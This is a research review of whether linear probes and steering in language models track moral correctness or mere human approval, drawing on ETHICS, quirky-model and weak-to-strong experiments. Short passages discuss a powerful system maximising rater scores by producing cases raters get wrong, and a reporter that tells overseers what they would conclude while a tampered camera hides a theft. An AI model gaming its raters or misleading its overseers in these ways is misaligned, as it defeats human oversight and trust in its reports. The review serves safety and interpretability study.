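A probe for good conduct should fail on the virtue items. Even the 67% score may not be a success. If the answers to the virtue items in this test were split as unevenly as those in Huang's sample, a probe could score 67% by giving the more common answer to a random 72% of the items.

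The failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is better evidence for Xu's view, since both questions are about something like approval. But a new question also changes the activations, which can make a probe inaccurate even when its direction is right. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the difference-in-means probe had w = (3, 1) and b = −4.5. Suppose a different question adds (3, 0) to every activation.

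| Sentence | New activation | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I returned the wallet I found. | (6, 1) | 14.5 | above 0.999 |
| I drove my neighbour to the hospital. | (5, 3) | 13.5 | above 0.999 |
| I read my sister's diary aloud at dinner. | (2, 2) | 3.5 | 0.971 |
| I kicked the dog for barking. | (3, 0) | 4.5 | 0.989 |

The probe now classifies all four acts as right, with near certainty, so its accuracy has fallen to 50%. Both good deeds still score far above both bad ones, so the direction still separates the two groups and only the threshold is wrong.

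Xu's probes failed in a similar way. Their outputs stayed close to 0 or 1 on parts of ETHICS they had not been trained on, even when accuracy was poor. The average gap between confidence and accuracy could exceed 0.4. Xu and colleagues think this happened because the model uses some of the same features for different kinds of ethics. A misplaced threshold would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, one could check whether items labeled right still tend to score higher than items labeled wrong, which accuracy doesn't measure.

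Similar failures occurred in all six models, so they are not specific to one. But all six received the same question formats, so we can't tell from this consistency whether ethics or format caused the failures. Transfer also declined in the last layers of every model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to ethical representations becoming more specialised, but a model also prepares its answer in those layers, and question format may matter most there.

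Probes trained on commonsense items transferred unusually badly in only one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Xu and colleagues suggest that Chinese ideas of common sense may be the reason, but this explanation is weak because the two Qwen models are also Chinese and did not show the same failure.

A better test would pair the same scenarios with several kinds of question, and use the same question for scenarios from different parts of the dataset. If probes still transferred unevenly between parts when the question was the same, that would be much stronger evidence for separate ethical dimensions.

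### Rewording and steering

After submitting their paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks, which weaken their interpretation. In one, they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated weakly. Taking cash from a wallet is just as wrong however one describes it, so a probe that tracked wrongness should have given both versions similar scores.

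The high accuracy on ETHICS is compatible with this result because the training and test items came from the same writing tasks and had the same format. A probe that learns phrasing associated with a label in that material can still do well on new items from it. Xu and colleagues conclude that their probes rely partly on surface wording, and that the patterns they found may reflect how people built each part of the dataset.

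This also undermines their argument that uneven transfer is evidence against surface cues. They reason that a probe that had learned generic cues would transfer evenly, but cues peculiar to one part of the dataset would transfer unevenly, and the rewording check suggests that the probes use such cues.

In the other check, the researchers steered the models along the probe directions, which changed how often the models chose A over B but did not make their answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the probes had learned the structure of the task rather than its ethical content. The probes read the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks for A or B, so they could easily have learned to predict which letter the model was about to give.

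But steering could hardly have improved accuracy, because adding the same direction to every activation pushes the model's verdicts on good and bad deeds the same way. Even a perfect verdict direction would only make the model label more deeds acceptable. Researchers could learn more by moving "acceptable" from A to B. Steering would still favour A if the direction represented the letter, but would switch to B if it represented the verdict.

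Steering may also fail because researchers apply it at the wrong layer. Huang and colleagues had two models reason step by step about items from Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101. They trained probes to predict how much each step drew on five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Another language model labeled the steps for training, and its labels described styles of reasoning rather than moral verdicts.

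These probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, but steering was roughly estimated to have its largest effects at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. Huang and colleagues also steered the models during answer generation. Before steering, reasoning that kept to one theory was more accurate than reasoning that switched, by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Steering raised the gap to 4.0 points in Qwen and removed it in Llama. A direction from a successful probe may therefore have little effect when used to steer a model, or its effect may differ between models.

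Xu and colleagues did find a link between their probes and the models' behaviour. They applied the deontology and utilitarianism probes to the same scenarios and measured the conflict between them as

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities, and each confidence c is 2|p − 0.5|. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, and C is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The three models tested answered each scenario ten times, and their answers varied more where C was high, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36.

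The correlation is unlikely to be chance, but it may have nothing to do with conflicting principles. Hard or ambiguous scenarios might make both the probes and the answers less consistent, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty. Each scenario also comes from only one part of ETHICS, so at least one of the two probes is always applied outside the part it was trained on. These probes can be confidently wrong there, so a high C may often mean only that a probe failed to transfer.

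### Are the directions specifically moral?

A probe that stays accurate under rewording might still track something broader than morality. Liga and colleagues tested this with their moral and non-moral phrase pairs, which matched in form and length. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In pairs about other norms, someone inspects or forgets a tent before a camping trip, greets or avoids the host of a party, or trims or hacks the hedges in front of a mansion. Five annotators who did not know the categories gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

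The components that the model used for both moral and other judgments were attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find them, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase in a pair and replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase. They measured each head's effect by the change in the model's answer.

The researchers took ten heads that had mattered for an earlier set of moral pairs and measured the heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs and on pairs about other norms. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 without that word, so the heads do not depend on the word.

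The ten heads also mattered for text that Liga and colleagues had not written. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, removing these heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1% to 3%.

Liga and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs alone, which were about tents, party hosts and hedges. The most important result for ethics probes is that adding this direction made all 14 models evaluate moral conduct more favourably. This happened for both good and bad deeds, as one would expect of a verdict direction. The corresponding direction from the moral pairs was similar, with a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 between the two, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

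The shared direction also changed evaluations of things, such as the taste of strawberries. Without the word "morally", the ten heads mattered as much when a person won or lost a raffle as when someone's conduct broke a norm. If a verdict probe is detecting a general sense of good and bad, that sense could therefore cover luck as well as manners and prudence.

The activations carry information about which standard is at stake even when the topic is the same. In one set of pairs, the two versions differed only in who might be harmed. For example, a driver leaves either a child's seatbelt or their own unfastened. A linear classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral version, where someone else bears the risk, 90% of the time. But removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A specifically moral probe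 could combine a verdict probe with one for moral subject matter and flag conduct only when both scores are high.

Liga and colleagues used auxiliary networks that break activations down into simpler features, and selected the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. These features turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally". When the prompt ended in that word, descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, the features' response to moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. Of Xu's five question formats, only the commonsense one includes "morally", which may be another reason its probe transfers badly.

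### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

A moral direction might be even broader and cover anything that people call "good". Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with sentences about 17 deeds, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication. They varied the number of grammatical mistakes in each sentence. People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two ratings.

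In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.46. When rating grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water projects. Cho and colleagues first reported this confusion between moral and grammatical good in 2025, in a version of the work that covered only those two kinds of good.

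The researchers also computed a moral direction as the difference in means between 48 good deeds and 48 bad ones. Positions along it correlated with human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, but not with ratings of the size of animals or the temperature of US states, so the direction does not track just any scale. Grammatical mistakes did not significantly affect a sentence's position on the moral direction in Qwen2.5-7B, but moral content did affect its position on the grammar direction.

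Reversing the moral component of the activations made the model's grammar ratings more accurate, which is evidence that moral information interferes with those ratings. It also lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. This direction therefore affects the model's moral ratings, which Xu's steering check did not establish for the ETHICS probes. But much of the model's ability to rate morality survived the reversal, and deleting the component had no reliable effect. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly. If so, a single probe direction captures only part of the moral information the model uses.

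Their results on economic value are harder to interpret. They added a watch or other object to each sentence and asked the models to rate the sentence's economic value. The ratings from Qwen2.5-7B correlated 0.73 with how moral the deed was and about 0.3 with the logarithm of the object's price. But the researchers had no human ratings of economic value to compare these with. A person rating a sentence about donating a kidney beside a nurse with a cheap watch might also think of the kidney's value.

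The relation between the moral and economic directions also varied by layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the two had a correlation of 0.37 at one early layer and −0.80 at a middle one. Results from a probe at one layer may therefore not hold at another.

Grammatical mistakes hardly affect the moral direction, so it does not represent everything people call good. This limits how general the evaluation direction in Liga's work is likely to be. The moral direction could still cover etiquette, prudence and good fortune, which Cho and colleagues did not vary.

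### Probes for kinds of moral concern

Other work from 2026 examines whether models represent morality as one thing or several. Much of it uses Moral Foundations Theory from psychology, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The labels in this work usually mark which concern a text raises, not whether the conduct described is right.

Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for six kinds of moral concern and compared their directions. The average cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for probes on a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore share something beyond the contrast between texts about a concept and neutral texts. This might be emotion, since sentences about betrayal or cruelty tend to be more emotionally charged than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges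 that the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating morality from convention. For each moral concern, they computed a direction between scenarios about that concern and control scenarios about social norms, then tested it on human-labelled Reddit posts. The care direction clearly separated posts about care from non-moral posts in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The fairness direction worked in Qwen, but in Llama it separated posts only weakly and sometimes the wrong way round.

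Steering with these directions changed how much importance the models gave to moral concerns when answering a questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, the care direction changed the care score nearly six times as much as the authority direction changed the authority score.

This still does not separate what is right from what people approve of. Dismissing a clerk because she got married raises a question of fairness whether people judge it right or wrong, so a fairness probe can score the case highly without indicating either verdict.

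Finer distinctions are also harder to recover with a linear probe, so a probe can do well on clear-cut verdicts while missing much of how people distinguish one moral concern from another. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested whether probes could predict ten-number profiles of how people categorise a text morally. The best result, in Llama-3.1-8B, was an R² of 0.26, meaning the probe explained about a quarter of the variation in the profiles. Vices were generally easier to predict than virtues.

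### Moral judgment and cultural pressure

Social Chemistry 101 would allow a more direct comparison, because it has separate labels for moral judgment and cultural pressure. No published study appears to have trained one probe on each label and compared them. The experiment would be fairly easy, since the labels already exist.

The probes would have to see only the action, such as "running a blender at 5am". The full rule includes the word "rude", so a probe could get the judgment label from that word alone. The test would also have to concentrate on actions where the two labels differ. If the labels match for 950 of 1,000 actions, a perfect probe for pressure would score 95% on moral judgment, and only the other 50 actions would reveal that it predicts pressure instead.

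Many of the mismatches Forbes and colleagues found are on disputed rules, so the comparison should hold expected agreement constant. Otherwise, a probe might separate the two groups by detecting controversy. Some rules have labels from several workers, which researchers could use to estimate how many of the mismatches are just noise.

If each probe followed its own label on actions where the two labels disagree, the model's activations would contain separate information about moral judgment and social pressure, which would be evidence against the idea that a moral probe only detects pressure. If both probes followed the pressure label, the moral probe would be detecting pressure. If neither did better than chance, the model might not represent the difference in a form that a linear probe can use, or the labels might be too noisy to tell.

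Researchers could also run a causal test by steering the model with each direction in turn and asking it both whether an action is wrong and whether other people would pressure someone not to do it. If the judgment direction mainly changed the first answer and the pressure direction mainly changed the second, the model would be using the two kinds of information differently.

Even that result would only separate the norms that members of a society state from the pressure they feel, and both are facts about that society. A worker in 1935 might have written that it is fine to fire a woman when she marries, and the correct judgment label for that rule would have been "good" or "OK".

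## Can a probe trained on approval labels find anything beyond approval?

Suppose researchers trained an ethics probe on labels from 1935. Most of the examples describe thefts, kindnesses and broken promises, and a few describe clerks fired for marrying. The annotators called those firings acceptable. Could the probe still score them as wrong?

There is a simple argument that a probe trained on approval labels can't find anything beyond approval. Training favours the probe direction that best fits the labels, and the labels record approval. On items where approval and moral correctness differ, a probe for correctness contradicts the labels, so it fits them worse than a probe for approval. The strength of this argument depends on how much worse the correctness probe fits, how the probe is fitted, and what the model represents.

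### The cost in errors

A fraction e of the items are divergent. The labels mostly follow approval but depart from it at a rate n, because annotators misread a scenario or press the wrong button. We assume these mistakes are random and equally common on all items.

A probe that follows approval perfectly disagrees with a label only when the annotator slipped, so its error rate is n. A probe that follows correctness perfectly has the same error rate on ordinary items. On a divergent item its verdict is the opposite of approval, so it matches the label only if the annotator slipped, and its error rate there is 1 − n. Its overall error rate is

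(1 − e)n + e(1 − n) = n + e(1 − 2n)

The correctness probe's error rate is therefore higher by e(1 − 2n). If 5% of items are divergent and 20% of labels are slips, the difference is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the approval probe disagrees with 20% of the labels and the correctness probe with 23%.

A gap of three percentage points is about 30 extra errors in a set of 1,000 examples, but only about one in a set of 40. If 50 of the 1,000 examples are divergent, chance would typically move the 30 up or down by about six, so approval would practically always fit better. In a set of 40 with two divergent examples, both of their labels follow approval 64% of the time, and approval fits better. Only one does 32% of the time, and the two probes tie. Neither does the remaining 4% of the time, and correctness fits better.

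This calculation compares two ideal probes, but training can produce many others. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, which is usually enough to fit any labels on 1,000 examples perfectly, including any slips. Researchers can limit this overfitting by penalising large weights. The penalty favours directions along which activations differ a lot, because the probe can then make confident predictions with small weights. The result therefore also depends on how strongly the model represents approval and correctness.

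### Errors that raters share

Errors that most annotators share are a problem because a probe can learn them, unlike random slips. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best explanation of raters' answers therefore has to include their errors.

Annotators in 1935 would have accepted dismissing a married woman from a bank, a school or a government office. A probe could learn that pattern from a few cases and apply it to a hospital.

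Yudkowsky's larger worry is a powerful system that maximises the scores raters give. Some of the highest scores go to cases that raters get wrong, so the system has a reason to produce such cases. In the calculation, e might be 5% in the training set but far higher among the outputs that a system chooses because a probe scores them well. A three-point gap in training is therefore weak evidence of the size of the gap in use.

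The claim about the best explanation holds for a learner with plenty of data and enough flexibility to find it, but a linear probe may lack both. The probe can only combine features that the model already makes available, so if none of them captures the raters' shared errors, it can't learn those errors well.

### What is so and what a person would conclude

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem for matters of fact. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. Researchers train an added component, called a reporter, on people's answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

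One possible reporter, the "direct translator", translates what the AI's own model of the room contains about the diamond into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened, but they differ if a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. A correctness probe is like the direct translator, and an approval probe is like the human simulator.

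If the people who label the training data never make a mistake, both reporters fit the labels equally well. Which reporter training produces then depends on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to arrive at one solution rather than others that fit equally well. Any systematic mistake in the labels makes the human simulator fit better, because it reproduces the mistake.

An inductive bias towards the direct translator could outweigh a few mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think that if training took 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would clearly be tolerable. Higher rates might be tolerable too, but the 5% rate in the calculation above is 500 times one in 10,000.

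Inductive bias may also favour the wrong reporter. Translating the AI's model of the world gets harder as that model grows larger and less like ours, while the difficulty of simulating a person depends only on the person. This argument doesn't apply directly to linear probes, which are too simple to simulate anyone. An approval direction and a correctness direction have the same number of weights, and a probe can use either only if the model has already computed the relevant feature.

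Training encourages language models to compute approval, because they learn to predict text that people wrote, and much of it is people reacting to what others have done. To predict the comments under a story about an affair, a model needs to estimate how readers will react, whether or not those reactions are right. It also needs some grasp of the reasons people give, such as that somebody was deceived or hurt, and those reasons bear on whether the reactions are right. But training pushes less strongly towards representing these reasons than towards representing the reactions themselves.

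One remedy Christiano and colleagues suggest for imperfect labels is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and to have another AI point out how the person might be mistaken. This should work well for a tampered camera but might work less well for the dismissed clerk, because errors that annotators share stay in the labels if they survive criticism. An annotator in 1935 might have reconsidered on being told that marriage had not changed the clerk's work, or might have answered that her husband's wage was enough for them both.

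### Could poor labels be enough?

Training on approval labels steers a probe away from correctness only if the training set contains enough items where correctness and approval diverge. With few or none, the labels fit both about equally well, and the probe will tend to use whichever the model represents more simply. Wentworth's hope in *Alignment By Default* depends on this kind of situation.

Networks trained for prediction often use a single direction or a few neurons to represent something as complicated as a tree. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction. It keeps the information about a tree that matters at a distance and drops the rest, such as the positions of its molecules, so it is useful to any system that predicts well with limited capacity. For similar reasons, Wentworth expects networks to represent human values simply.

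People then train a second system on data about what humans want, and give it access to the first. The data come from a flawed process, but the easiest way to fit them may be to use the concept of human values that the first system already contains. For this to work, the data must be good enough to pick out that concept but too poor to reveal how the labelling process departs from it. Wentworth concedes that this range of data quality "may not even exist".

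Wentworth thought the simple representation was about 70% likely and, given that representation, put the chance of alignment by this path at 10–20%. The overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth's target is human values, which differ from moral correctness if what people value is mistaken, but the argument has the same form for either target.

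Adding a third probe to the error calculation gives some idea of how wide the window is. This probe follows a feature unrelated to morality, so it matches the labels half the time. With 5% of items divergent, the error rates are as follows.

| The probe follows | No slips | 20% slips | 40% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Correctness | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| An unrelated feature | 50% | 50% | 50% |

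Wentworth relies on noise to hide the labelling process. Random rating errors narrow the gap between approval and correctness from five points to three to one, but they also narrow the gap between correctness and the unrelated feature, from 45 points to 27 to nine. The second gap stays nine times the first, so this kind of noise makes the raters' shared errors harder to detect only by making morality equally harder to detect. Having fewer items on which approval and correctness differ helps much more. If such items make up 1% of the set, the second gap is 49 times the first.

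A small training set might also fall in the window. With 40 examples and 20% slips, a correctness probe makes about 11 fewer errors than a probe for the unrelated feature, and only about one more than an approval probe. But a real activation has an enormous number of directions, and many would fit 40 labels perfectly by chance. A set this small can therefore select a moral concept only if the model represents it prominently enough for training to find it with very little guidance.

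One commenter on the essay objected that a system that predicts people well will also contain concepts of what people *say* about values, probably one for each of several groups. Labels based on what people say will fit those concepts better than actual human values, and the more groups there are, the more likely one of these concepts is to fit the labels best. Wentworth agreed and confirmed that this was basically why the estimate of 10–20% was so low.

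The objection is stronger for ethics probes, because the labels in ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 come from particular groups of mostly English-speaking workers, and a model may represent those groups' opinions specifically. A probe that departs from its annotators' approval may therefore have found some other group's approval rather than correctness.

The same commenter suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, so that training has to use something else. One could try this with a probe by finding the approval direction, deleting it from the activations and training again. But approval and correctness agree on most items, so a direction fitted to approval labels may also contain some of the correctness feature, and deleting the direction would remove that too.

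### Is the concept already in the model?

Wentworth's argument depends on the model having a usable moral concept before anyone trains it on moral labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested something close to this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used models trained only to predict text and tried to recover the ETHICS labels without showing the models any of them.

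Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can guess each label from all the others. It rates each set with the score

U = αP − I

The model computes the probability of each example's assigned label given the other labeled examples, and P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being marked correct, and α sets the balance between P and I.

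If the four sentences about the wallet, the neighbour, the diary and the dog are labeled by right and wrong, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9, so that P is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels are arbitrary and the probabilities are only 0.6, P is −2.04, so the search ranks the first set of labels higher.

The search starts from about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower U, which helps it escape a bad start.

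The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the search did no better than chance at picking the preferred poems. Success on moral labels is therefore some evidence that the model already had a matching concept.

Alizadeh and colleagues took 1,024 items from each part of ETHICS except virtue. On commonsense items, Llama-3.1-8B matched 65% of the annotators' labels when asked directly and 86% after the search. Mistral-7B went from 67% to 96%. On deontology and justice, Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 58% to 80%. The utilitarian items were the hardest, with both smaller models reaching only 60% and Llama-3.1-70B reaching 82%. On a sample from Commonsense Norm Bank, all four models matched at least 81% of the labels.

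These are good results for a method that uses no labels, though the researchers told the models what to look for by including the claim "What I did was clearly wrong" in each commonsense prompt. The utilitarian scores fit this explanation, since those items are about pleasantness and a concept of wrongness is little help with them.

The scores measure agreement with annotators, so they can't show which concept the search found. Mistral-7B scored 96%, which means its labels differed from the annotators' on about 41 commonsense items. A search that found approval would get that score if it mislabeled those items, but so would a search that found correctness and made no mistakes, if the annotators had mislabeled them.

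For some items, there is little difference between what people approve of and the correct answer. For example, one sample question from Norm Bank is whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Politeness is largely a matter of what people accept, so a model can answer correctly by representing convention alone.

Alizadeh and colleagues also reran the human rights test from the Delphi project, whose answers come from the Universal Declaration rather than from a crowd. The text-prediction models got 11.97% of the statements wrong on average when asked directly, and 4.1% after the search. But the Declaration is itself widely approved, so this test doesn't separate approval from correctness either. The method may also have had an advantage here. The right answer to a statement about, say, property is the same for all 213 kinds of people, and a search for labels that predict one another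 would favour uniform answers whether or not they were correct.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason to suspect that label-free methods find approval. It tested several of them on data in which another feature competed with the one the prompt asked for. When the prompt asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. On arithmetic problems, adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The paper did not test the full search by Wen's team, but it included a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

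If approval is more prominent in a model than correctness, the search may therefore still find approval even when the prompt uses the word "wrong". But Wen and colleagues matched the true labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so in matters of fact the search doesn't always end up with what most people believe.

### Mixed directions and missing ones

A probe can also learn a mixture of approval and correctness. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the first positive when people approve of an act and the second positive when the act is right. If both numbers have size 1, an ordinary good deed is (1, 1), an ordinary bad deed is (−1, −1), and the dismissal, which people approved of although it was wrong, is (1, −1).

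If 5% of items are still divergent and 20% are still slips, but mistakes are equally common both ways, the difference-in-means direction depends on how large each feature is.

| Size of approval feature | Size of correctness feature | Direction w | Score of an ordinary good deed | Score of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (2.4, 1.08) | 5.88 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.2, 1.08) | 2.28 | 0.12 |
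| 1 | 2 | (1.2, 2.16) | 5.52 | −3.12 |

The threshold is zero, so in the last row the probe scores the dismissal as wrong, although four-fifths of the labels on such items are the opposite. The difference in means weights each feature by its size and by how well it correlates with the labels, and in this example correctness correlates with them nearly as well as approval does. So the short argument at the start does not always hold. A probe trained on approval labels can find correctness, provided the model represents correctness more strongly than approval and researchers use a method like this one.

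Logistic regression would give a different result. Given whether people approve of an act, whether the act is right adds no information about the label. With enough data, the weight on correctness shrinks to zero, however large that feature is. Marks and Tegmark's reason for preferring the difference in means is therefore very important here.

The middle row is probably the most misleading in practice. The dismissal scores 0.12, barely above the threshold, so it looks like a borderline case. If a company sends borderline cases to human reviewers, someone would check it, but they would probably share the annotators' view.

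All three rows assume that the model has a correctness feature, but it may not. The model could represent approval, harm and deception without having any direction for what is right when people are mistaken. In that case, the best a probe can do is combine the features the model does have. Even with flawless correctness labels, the probe's accuracy would barely reveal that the correctness feature is missing, because approval and correctness diverge on so few items.

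A model may also have the necessary information in a form that a linear probe can't use. The models that Liga and colleagues tested could distinguish which standard applied, but they used the same attention heads for moral and other verdicts. Although the experiment did not vary approval, a model could similarly use one verdict feature for both approved acts and right acts, and a separate feature for whether people are mistaken.

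Whether an act is right would then depend on both features together. An act is right if people approve and are not mistaken, or if they disapprove and are mistaken. If approval is 1 and disapproval is −1, and "not mistaken" is 1 and "mistaken" is −1, the right acts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the wrong ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so any linear probe gives them the same average score, and no threshold can separate them. The model might still answer correctly if asked whether the practice was unjust, because its later layers can combine the two features.

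### Where would the right answers come from?

To learn which direction a probe has found, researchers would have to test it on items where approval and the correct verdict differ, and they would need the correct verdicts to score it. They can't take these from the original annotators, whose labels are wrong on exactly those items. A second crowd's labels would record that crowd's approval. Someone could review the 41 items on which Mistral-7B disagreed with the ETHICS annotators, but the reviewer's judgments would need checking in the same way.

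Suppose a probe trained on labels from 1935 scored the clerk's dismissal as wrong, as people today do. It would have gone beyond the approval of 1935, but it might have found present-day approval, because current language models are also trained on what later generations wrote. Researchers could repeat the test with a model trained only on text from before 1935. The same result would then be stronger evidence of something beyond approval, but the training text would still include the writing of dissenters of the time, and the probe might be tracking their opinion. Each test of this kind can rule out the approval of one population as the explanation, but not the approval of others.

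A probe can be tested for consistency without verdicts on the individual cases. Christiano and colleagues consider comparing a reporter's answers across similar cases, where a human simulator may be inconsistent because people notice tampering in one case and miss it in the other. The moral version would compare the dismissal of a female clerk for marrying with an otherwise identical case in which the clerk is a man. If a probe condemns one dismissal and accepts the other, either it isn't tracking correctness or the clerk's sex matters morally. Most people now would say sex doesn't matter here, but many in 1935 thought it did, and deciding which differences matter is itself a moral judgment. A probe could also pass the test by tracking the approval of people who happen to be consistent.

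Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods can fail silently where nobody has the right answers, and a probe can fail the same way on divergent items. Researchers can still reasonably treat some moral verdicts as known, such as the wrongness of the 1935 dismissal, and score a probe against them. But people today are confident about those verdicts, so a probe for present-day approval would also pass. To tell that probe from one for correctness, researchers would need cases that people today get wrong, and no one can yet say with confidence which those are.

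## What do experiments show where the true answer is known?

In arithmetic and matters of fact, researchers know the right answers, so they can corrupt the labels, or train a model to give wrong answers, and check whether a probe still tracks the right ones. Ethics lacks cases where the labels are wrong and the right answer is known, so these experiments are the closest thing to a test of whether a probe can do better than its labels. They assume that there is a truth to find, which some philosophers deny about ethics.

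### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models, which make systematic mistakes when a prompt contains a certain name, to separate what a model outputs from what its activations contain. They further trained (fine-tuned) eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob".

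| Question | Rule for Bob's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes, if the accompanying passage contains it |
| Is this review positive or negative? | Positive, if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

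The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's wrong answers, while a probe for the truth would stay correct. In a harder version, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition problems, for example, the hard questions had larger numbers.

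The score was the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The researchers then worked out how much of a gap the probe had recovered:

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling averaged 0.87, and the best probing method scored 0.79. That method closed about 0.26 of the 0.34 gap, which Mallen and colleagues report as 75%. They report 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

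These probes were mostly at middle layers. At later layers, some probes followed the model's wrong output instead, so a probe that was always right on Alice's questions could still fail on Bob's.

The 89% and 75% results are encouraging because they show that a probe for the truth can keep working when the model's answers are wrong. But those probes learned from correct labels. An ethics probe has a harder task because its training labels already contain errors.

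The floor is closer to the moral case because those probes learned from Bob's labels. Their average of 0.53 means that their scores on hard questions were almost unrelated to the truth. Yet probes trained on correct labels scored about 0.86 on the same layer of the same models, also in Bob's prompts. A linear probe could therefore find the truth, but Bob's labels led the probes to something else. When the researchers moved probes from Bob's prompts to Alice's, the probes did not switch to the model's output there either, although it was now correct.

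This comparison is more extreme than the moral one, because Bob must have been wrong on a large share of items in most tasks and the floor comes from the last layer, where the model is preparing Bob's answer. In the capitals task, Bob's rule is usually right, as conventional approval may be. The floor there was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones scored below the floor. The harder questions lowered their scores by more than the difference between the two kinds of label. An ethics dataset with few divergent items would have the same problem, since a small difference in accuracy could easily come from something else.

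### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model to stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, some of which were wrong. Here the floor is the small model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers.

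The large models nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap, though the median was about 25% with the weakest teacher. On chess puzzles, models trained by the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it. In reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the large models usually recovered only about 10%. Reward modelling is the task most like predicting approval, and the researchers don't know why its results were so much worse.

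The language tasks included the justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism parts of ETHICS, but not the commonsense part, where the task is closest to judging whether an act is wrong. The researchers hid the dataset names in their plots, so there are no separate figures for ETHICS. Even full recovery would only mean matching the crowd, because the crowd's labels are the "correct answers" in ETHICS.

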